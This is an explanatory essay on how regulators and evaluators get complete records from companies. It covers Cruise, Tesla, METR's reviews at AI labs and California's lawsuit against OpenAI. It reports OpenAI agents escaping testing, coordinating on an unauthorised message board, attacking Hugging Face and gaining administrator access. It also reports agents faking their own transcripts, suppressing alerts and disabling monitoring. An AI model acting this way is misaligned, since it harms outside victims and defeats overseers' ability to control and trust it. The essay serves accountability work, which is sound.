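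The three payments total about $2.1 million, less than the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured woman, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). Losing the permit probably hurt Cruise far more. Within days it took its driverless cars off the road in every city. It then recalled all 950 of them, and in December it cut almost a quarter of its workforce. The crash would have hurt Cruise even if it had been candid, so the omission doesn't account for all of this. But for Cruise, as for Volkswagen, a regulator's power to keep its cars off the road was a bigger threat than a fine.

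### Tesla's missing crash data

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S hit a couple standing by their parked vehicle at the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured. The driver said he had been using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises, and had looked away to pick up a dropped phone.

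Immediately after the crash, the car sent Tesla's servers a "collision snapshot", a file that included what its cameras had detected. The servers sent back a confirmation, and the car marked its own copy for deletion. All of this happened automatically, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, at a meeting one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. A technician copied some data onto a memory stick and told the officer the data was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony when it found evidence that the computer had been transmitting data at the time.

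Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, which told them it did not have the snapshot. In 2024, after years of asking, their lawyers recovered both computers from the police. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The families' expert, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected strongly because starting the computer could trigger software updates that might destroy the evidence. After long negotiations, he examined an exact copy of its contents instead. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

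The confirmation proved that Tesla had once received the snapshot, so the company could not say that it had never arrived, though it could still say that it had lost it. Outsiders can rarely prove that a record existed when a company says it has no data.

Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did," its lawyer told the jury. An engineer who managed part of the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in the central database. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless another copy survived elsewhere at Tesla.

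### What the snapshot showed, and the verdict

The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, but had still planned a path straight through Angulo's truck. Tesla's lawyer said the data proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and that the company would never have hidden such helpful evidence. The families argued that the car had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. Both could be right, and in 2025 the jury divided the blame, finding Tesla 33% responsible and awarding $243 million against the company.

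The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to repay what the families had spent recovering it. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and blamed a "ridiculous perfect storm". Tesla said it would appeal, and in August 2025 it asked the judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the dispute over the data was irrelevant to the case. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably influenced the verdict significantly.

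Before the trial, Tesla had itself published a complaint about omissions, *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, which accused the *Washington Post* of leaving out important facts, including that the families had first sued the driver and settled with him.

### When the model runs only on the developer's computers

Oversight bodies can compare accounts of an AI model just as easily as accounts of a car. Suppose two regulators and an outside evaluator each ask a developer for a list of incidents in the same six months. If one list has nine entries and another has six, the developer has to explain the difference, which may have a good reason, such as different definitions of an incident. Developers often share information in confidence, which could stop the oversight bodies from exchanging it. The oversight bodies could still try to agree in advance to compare the names, dates and lengths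 of the files they receive. Comparing lengths would have been enough to distinguish a 45-second video from one that ended at the first stop.

Officials can also ask for original files instead of a presentation. A developer might show them selected parts of a log on a shared screen, as Cruise did with its video. If officials have the whole log, they can search it, replay it and show it to an expert, and nobody can later dispute what the developer provided. If they have to start with a presentation, they should record it.

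When a model runs only on the developer's machines, however, officials can't easily tell whether a file is the original. One safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer would send the regulator the hash of a log on the day of an incident, before anyone knew which parts would matter. If the log it handed over months later had the same hash, the regulator would know that nobody had edited it since. The hash would not show whether the developer had left something out before calculating it.

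Of the methods used in these cases, recovering records from hardware is the hardest to apply to AI developers. The families' lawyers succeeded because the police had kept the car's computers for five years. A customer who uses an AI model over the internet has no such hardware, only a record of their own questions and the model's replies. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud company may have records of when they ran and how much data they sent. Like the confirmation in the Tesla case, these could prove that a test took place even if they didn't show the result. A test on the developer's own machines may leave no trace outside the company, so investigators would need the developer's cooperation or a court order to inspect its records.

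Some AI models run on equipment that customers own, such as cars, robots and laptops, which investigators could examine after an accident. But even the owner may not be able to read the data on it. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its crash data, and he could not extract the same file from a car that crashed today.

A regulator could create an outside copy where none exists by requiring the developer's systems to send each safety-test log to an independent custodian as they write it. The logs would be encrypted so that the custodian could store them but not read them. Investigators would get the key only after an incident or with a court's permission. Storing every log would be expensive, and the logs could contain trade secrets, so a regulator might limit the requirement to tests of the most dangerous abilities. The custodian would also have to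 keep the logs for a long time, since the Tesla data came to light more than five years after the crash.

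## METR's reviews inside AI companies, 2026

Outsiders rarely have evidence about an AI model comparable to the wrecked car's computer that the families suing Tesla could examine, so in 2026 several developers let evaluators look at internal company records. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, carried out some of the most detailed of these reviews. It had no power to demand information. Each company took part voluntarily, controlled what METR saw and could remove confidential material from what METR published. METR therefore had to find out whether a company had shown it everything relevant, and then explain its conclusions to readers who would see less evidence than it had.

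### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, is based on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether a company's own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought (the text a model writes while it reasons), and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly resistant to security and monitoring.

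METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the company decided which of its non-public information METR could use, METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve that report, though METR had needed approval under some earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

A company could, however, leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. Perhaps none did, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth company started and then quit after seeing its private report. Silence is ambiguous in the same way in Dye's model. Being able to leave also gave the companies that stayed some leverage, since METR knew any of them could still quit. METR could remove most of this problem next time by naming the participants before it starts.

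Companies could also redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR therefore opens its reports with a redaction summary statement. In this one, METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

Such a statement is useful because the people making it have read the missing passages. If a company removes something that METR considers important, METR has to note the removal or qualify the statement, so readers can tell that evidence was withheld even though they cannot see it. But METR decides what counts as important, which it called a subjective judgement. It acknowledged that companies had removed interesting details supporting its main claims, and that these removals had not led it to qualify the statement.

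The statement also covers only material that METR saw. If a company had five serious incidents and told METR about three, METR could publish all three and truthfully declare that nothing important was redacted. To judge the risk of such an omission, a reader has to look at how METR obtained its evidence.

### The right conclusion on too little evidence

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with its conclusion, but found that the report did not adequately support it.

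Anthropic's evidence included a survey of people inside the company who used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

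METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. If Anthropic had summarised the review as "METR agrees that the risk is very low", the summary would have been true but would have omitted METR's main criticism.

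METR published two versions of the review, one covering the report as METR received it and one covering changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the first, so that a later correction can't conceal what Anthropic originally wrote. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

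### Seven questions for OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California later sued OpenAI over the attack. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

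METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but found a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had agreed to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and what did OpenAI use them for?
- What instructions did the agents have?
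- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the hacking test itself contribute to their behaviour?

In an earlier post about how to investigate such incidents, METR had proposed questions much like the first six. OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR answered that the test did contribute, because its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the permitted way, and such tasks push an agent to look for ways to cheat.

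The investigation's scope excluded three subjects from METR's earlier post: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators had too little time to cover everything, but most of the excluded subjects concerned OpenAI's own conduct, while the question OpenAI added was about someone else's test. METR listed the exclusions, so readers can see what its account does not cover.

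OpenAI also chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to break into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI said it started the period when a model first gained administrator rights over the software hosting the message board, and ended it with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside the investigators' scope.

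About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that METR could not use. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not access it either. So the investigators could read what the agents had written, but could not put one back in the same situation to see whether it would attack again. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

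OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so METR paraphrased others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. According to the redaction summary statement, which is almost the same as the one in the Frontier Risk Report, OpenAI redacted nothing important except where noted.

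### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, the team began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and asked for more. OpenAI supplied about 200 others and, late on the last day, a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The team wrote in its first draft that it could not reach confident conclusions, partly because it did not know how OpenAI had assembled the datasets or what was missing.

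On 3 August, METR sent OpenAI a list of further data it wanted and offered to go ahead without it, as long as the report clearly described the gap. METR reports that OpenAI chose to go ahead without the data because collecting everything would have taken substantially longer.

During the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had selected the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. This is a sensible way to find the intruders quickly, but it could easily miss an agent that helped organise the attack without using any of the search terms.

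The investigators tested the set of 285 transcripts by drawing 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an author in the set. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then drew a much larger sample, picked out about 300 messages clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, the true share was probably around 30%.

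The larger sample made the estimate more precise. Three out of fifteen is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%, so the transcripts might have covered nearly half of the attack messages. With 300 messages, the interval around 25% is about 20% to 30%.

OpenAI shared this result on 12 August and invited the team back. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts. It had selected every ExploitGym transcript from the two models between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's name followed by "zz", the letters with which agents began their messages. Some were already in the first set, so the combined total was about 1,300.

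| Visit | Transcripts available | What METR knew about completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Almost nothing |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | They covered roughly 30% of messages about the attack, as OpenAI later calculated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They covered a bit over 90% of all activity on the message board |

A selection made by a rule like this is much easier to check, because an investigator can work out what the rule would miss and ask the company to run it again. The fuller set also changed the findings, because on the third visit the team learned that some agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts, which bore directly on the question about concealment.

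METR's account gives no reason to think that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead anyone. OpenAI was still investigating the attack, and it ran the larger test that confirmed the gap. But a company that did intend to mislead could have made the same selection and given the same explanation. The investigators discovered how much was missing only because they also had the message board.

### Tracing 100 messages

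The team repeated the test on the larger set, drawing 100 random messages written between 7 and 13 July and leaving out the file fragments. For each message, an AI system searched the transcripts for the exact point where an agent wrote it, and tried other methods if the first search failed.

It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the responsible agent but not the action, often because the transcript stopped too early or a reset of the agent's computer had wiped part of the record. It could not trace the last message. METR concluded that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, although the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it because parts had been lost.

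How much can 100 messages prove? Suppose that a fraction $f$ of all messages came from agents whose transcripts are missing. A randomly chosen message then has a chance of $1-f$ of coming from an agent in the set. If $n$ messages are drawn at random, the chance that every one of them comes from an agent in the set, so that the sample misses the gap completely, is

$$(1-f)^n.$$

With $f$ = 5% and $n$ = 100, this is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. With $f$ = 1%, it is 37%.

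| Share of messages with no transcript | Chance that 100 messages miss the gap | Chance that 1,000 messages miss the gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Practically zero | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,200 | 92% | 43% | About 3,600 |

If every agent wrote equally often, the last row represents one missing agent out of 1,200. A random sample of 100 would almost certainly not reveal that the agent was missing, even if that agent had planned the attack. An investigator who worries about a single important agent should therefore add a targeted sample, for example by tracing every message that assigned work to others.

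METR's sample of 100 messages contained one that nobody could trace. If 4.7% of all messages had come from agents outside the set, a sample of that size would still contain at most one of them about 5% of the time. The sample therefore supports "over 95%" reasonably well, but "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than 100 messages alone can establish. The calculation also assumes that the AI system never matched a message to the wrong agent. Such mistakes would make the transcripts look more complete than they were.

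### When both records come from the developer

The test worked because each message was recorded in two places, on the board and in its author's transcript. But OpenAI supplied both records, so if an agent's transcript and all its messages were missing, the investigators could not have detected the omission by sampling the remaining messages. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

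Some communication was missing because agents had also exchanged messages elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the messages that passed through the software hosting it. METR found the estimate consistent with what it knew but did not investigate it carefully.

Hugging Face had records that OpenAI could not edit. The date on which Hugging Face publicly reported cutting off the intruders matched OpenAI's transcripts. An investigator could check much more thoroughly whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 random intrusions from Hugging Face's server logs and looking for each one in the transcripts. This check would not cover agents that never reached Hugging Face.

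OpenAI's agents, as well as its staff, might have altered the records. At least 96 transcripts contained results that agents had faked. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. It says agents had gained administrator rights over a system running the board's software by 19 July, so they could have changed or deleted messages before the copy was made. METR thought this unlikely. Volkswagen's employees had to delete documents themselves, but an AI developer's product might delete records without being told to, which strengthens the case for sending logs to an outside custodian as a model produces them.

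The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so nobody could tell from them which agent did something first. The team estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. To test this method, it hid some of the known times and predicted them from the others. The median error was about 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes.

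Nobody could have read all of this material in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators relied on AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the attackers. One assistant overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the assistants had lied.

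A model from another developer could have repeated some of the analysis. OpenAI would be very unlikely to send confidential transcripts to a rival, but it could let investigators run a model with published weights on its own machines.

### Disputes over publication

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. People in the field call them embedded evaluators. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

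Within a month, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could take them to rivals. They were discussing whether their own employees should observe the evaluators at work, and whether to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters did not name its sources, and the terms were changing quickly.

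Both precautions protect secrets, but they also make evasive answers harder to catch. An engineer may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is listening. An evaluator who works at only one company can't notice that two companies describe the same incident differently. Another person told Reuters that material a lab considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. If so, a redaction made only for commercial reasons can remove evidence that readers need to judge that risk.

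The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, had published its own conditions in September. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), it wanted evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors. It also wanted them to be able to reach the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation, and it wanted each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among dozens who signed.

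In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them got company equipment and workspace, while Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions.

Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they had begun under the older terms. They had seen only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it altogether, but did neither.

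In its next assessment, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, although the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests.

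METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction statement unlike the earlier ones. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers progress faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

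| Work by METR | What the company could do | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact or anonymise its information, or leave silently | Nothing important, except where noted |
| Investigation at OpenAI, August | Redact non-public information | Nothing important, except where noted |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Redact or veto any of it | None |
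| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

According to these statements, the review that Anthropic could have vetoed had no redactions, while the assessment under newer terms was heavily redacted. This is probably because METR had seen much more the second time, so there was more to remove. A statement that nothing was redacted is therefore weak evidence of openness unless the reader also knows how much the evaluator saw.

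METR found one selective answer because it had access to a private document. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure of this in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

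The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. Comparing the public report with the private one revealed the difference, much as the FDA's files had revealed what the drug journals left out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

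### OpenAI's rule on what employees say

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR would examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. METR could set its own priorities within that run. Apollo would place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers.

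*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms Apollo published. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It may publish claims based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal.

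This rule is useful because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong, whereas a company has to stand behind a statement it attests to. But under such a rule, an evaluator who heard the Volkswagen engineer depart from the approved script could have published the admission only after Volkswagen confirmed it or after finding separate proof. The right to report a refusal makes the rule less restrictive. Evaluators should report every refusal, because one reported only occasionally looks like an accusation.

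Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of assessors, but argued that access to selected models and data falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

### Three dismissals

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records exist and what to ask for. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

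The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

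Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to an evaluator it invited in. But employees don't know the details either, and some will probably decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that effect by publishing a rule on what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission. The Forum demands that evaluators be protected from retaliation, but this would achieve little if the employees who speak to them had no similar protection.

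### What METR gives up for access

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR admitted that its need for good relations with AI companies affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. When METR drafted its report on the OpenAI investigation, it was also influenced by the possibility that the report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. It stood by its conclusions in both cases.

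A reader commenting on the Frontier Risk Report argued that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. This description of the bargaining is hard to dispute, because if METR refuses a company's terms, it learns nothing, while the company can look for a more agreeable evaluator. METR avoids one common conflict of interest by taking no payment for such work, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the August investigation. Anthropic, by contrast, pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

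The best argument for METR's approach is that in less than three weeks, without a court order, OpenAI went from providing 80 selected transcripts to providing a nearly complete set. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit for its models tenfold so that they could analyse the data in time. An evaluator on hostile terms with OpenAI would probably have received much less or spent months negotiating.

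*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity after the investigation, partly answers the worry about friendly evaluators. Cotra argues that most of companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, so evaluators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could judge its reasoning for themselves, and a company would find it harder to get away with choosing an overly friendly evaluator. Cotra concedes that the Hugging Face report did not include the team's prompts or code. By the same standard, the November assessment of Anthropic falls well short, because readers can't examine most of the best evidence, however careful METR was.

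Cooperation worked in August because OpenAI was willing to close the gap once METR had measured it. It would work much less well with a developer that had something serious to hide, because that developer could narrow the questions, refuse the data or decline to take part. The companies promised the White House that they would use outside auditors, but that promise does not by itself give an auditor the right to a particular file.

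An evaluator without legal powers can still publish a list of what it asked for and did not get. In their second draft, submitted on 7 August, the investigators warned that they might be missing important events because most of the relevant activity was not in their data. OpenAI invited them back five days later. It may simply have finished collecting the transcripts, but it also knew that the warning would be published if nothing changed.

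## Government inquiries into OpenAI's agent incidents, 2026

Governments can force OpenAI to hand over records that METR could only request. In the autumn of 2026, California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, each ordered OpenAI to produce information about its safety incidents. In Australia, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about an OpenAI agent that had broken into a government health portal. California then sued OpenAI. Its case includes the difference between the more than 80 incidents OpenAI reportedly acknowledged to investigators and the 27 it had disclosed to the public. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

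### The subpoena and what OpenAI sent

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the July attack on Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). He served an investigative subpoena (an order to produce information) on 30 September and announced it the next day. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models.

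California Attorney General Bonta filed his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta makes his allegations "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but does not know at first hand.

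He alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms. He also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) also quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply".

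OpenAI disputes this, but only in general terms. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That could be true even if OpenAI withheld most of what Bonta wanted.

Forty-seven days isn't long for a large document request. Companies often negotiate the scope of a subpoena and deliver documents in batches, and OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to check records of a break-in for details that could help another attacker. OpenAI also told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, the most damaging number in the complaint, and a company determined to reveal nothing would hardly have disclosed it.

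The redactions are harder to explain, because someone outside OpenAI has already received each of these communications. OpenAI might still have hidden the name of a victim that wanted to stay anonymous. Bonta can test this by asking the recipients for their copies and comparing them with the redacted versions. That would show exactly what OpenAI removed, which investigators can rarely find out about a redacted document.

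### What the 80 and the 27 might count

Bonta writes that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". In his press release, the number is "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire. The complaint contrasts this with the 27 such incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). When Bonta gives the larger figure, he does not say what period it covers or what OpenAI counted as losing control.

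The definition matters because a single event can produce wildly different numbers. The table gives several ways to count the attack on Hugging Face.

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Attacks | 1 |
| AI models involved | 2, or 3 in an early report |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 |
| Separate actions by the attackers | About 17,600 |

*California's OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's automated comparison of reports on the lawsuit from 14 news outlets, found that they put the number of attackers at anywhere from two to about 700 and the length of the attack at two to seven days. The outlets differed without hiding anything from readers, because some counted models while others counted agents, and they probably measured the attack from different starting points.

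The figures of 80 and 27 may also measure different things. The Stochastic Parrot notes that one outlet, NOTUS, described the 27 as public disclosures about misaligned models, meaning models whose behaviour departs from what their developer intended. A model that lies about finishing a task is misaligned, but its developer hasn't necessarily lost control of it. One public report might also describe several incidents. The number of undisclosed incidents depends on how the two lists overlap.

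| If the 27 public disclosures... | Incidents left undisclosed, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| each describe a different loss of control | 53 |
| include 10 about other kinds of misbehaviour | 63 |
| each cover three losses of control | None |

The difference between the two numbers is therefore a good reason to ask for a list, but it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI concealed 53 incidents. For each incident, the list would need to give the date, the model involved, and either the public report that covers it or the reason none does.

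OpenAI may also have been working through a backlog. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, in which it promised to track and disclose such behaviour and released six reports on what it had observed in the previous six months. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*. If these belong to the same series as the 27, OpenAI added 13 cases in the first month and 8 in the second. At those rates, another 53 would take four to seven months.

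That would explain a gap in public disclosure, but it is a weaker excuse for keeping details from Bonta. OpenAI could not have counted more than 80 incidents without some record of each, so it could have given him a provisional list and corrected it later. A company worried that the state might quote mistaken early descriptions in court could label each entry as confirmed or still under review.

OpenAI called its first six reports "examples" rather than a complete account, which should have warned a careful reader that there were others. But a reader can't tell from the word how many cases the company left out. Publishing the total alongside the examples would solve this without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

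The choice of unit could also affect the penalty. California law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, too little to deter a company this size. If it instead counted a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct, which could cost it far more than $400,000.

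### Assurances about testing

Bonta accuses OpenAI of reassuring the public about its testing while knowing, or having reason to know, that the safeguards were inadequate. The table lists the alleged assurances alongside the evidence the state cites, and the last column shows what that evidence does not settle.

| Alleged assurance | Evidence cited by the state | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests its models in secure environments that can contain them. | Agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Others gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. | Whether staff knew of the weaknesses when the company gave the assurance |
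| Experimental tests run under strict control and constant oversight. | For weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. It says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. | Whether anyone saw the signs |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own safety policy, calls for continuous, robust monitoring. | OpenAI allegedly never put such monitoring in place. It later reported that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. | Whether monitoring was absent everywhere or failed in particular systems |

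The state's phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different failures. If engineers saw the alerts and carried on, the assurance of constant oversight was false and somebody at OpenAI knew it. If the monitoring never produced an alert, the company may have sincerely believed its assurance. Internal alert logs and messages between engineers could show which happened, but Bonta says he did not get records of this kind. Some evidence should also exist outside the company, since he alleges that the escaped agents were misusing other organisations' resources.

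Whether an assurance was evasive also depends partly on when the company gave it. OpenAI told METR's investigators that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. An assurance given in March might have been reasonable at the time, but the same assurance in June would be much harder to defend if anyone responsible for it knew about the boards.

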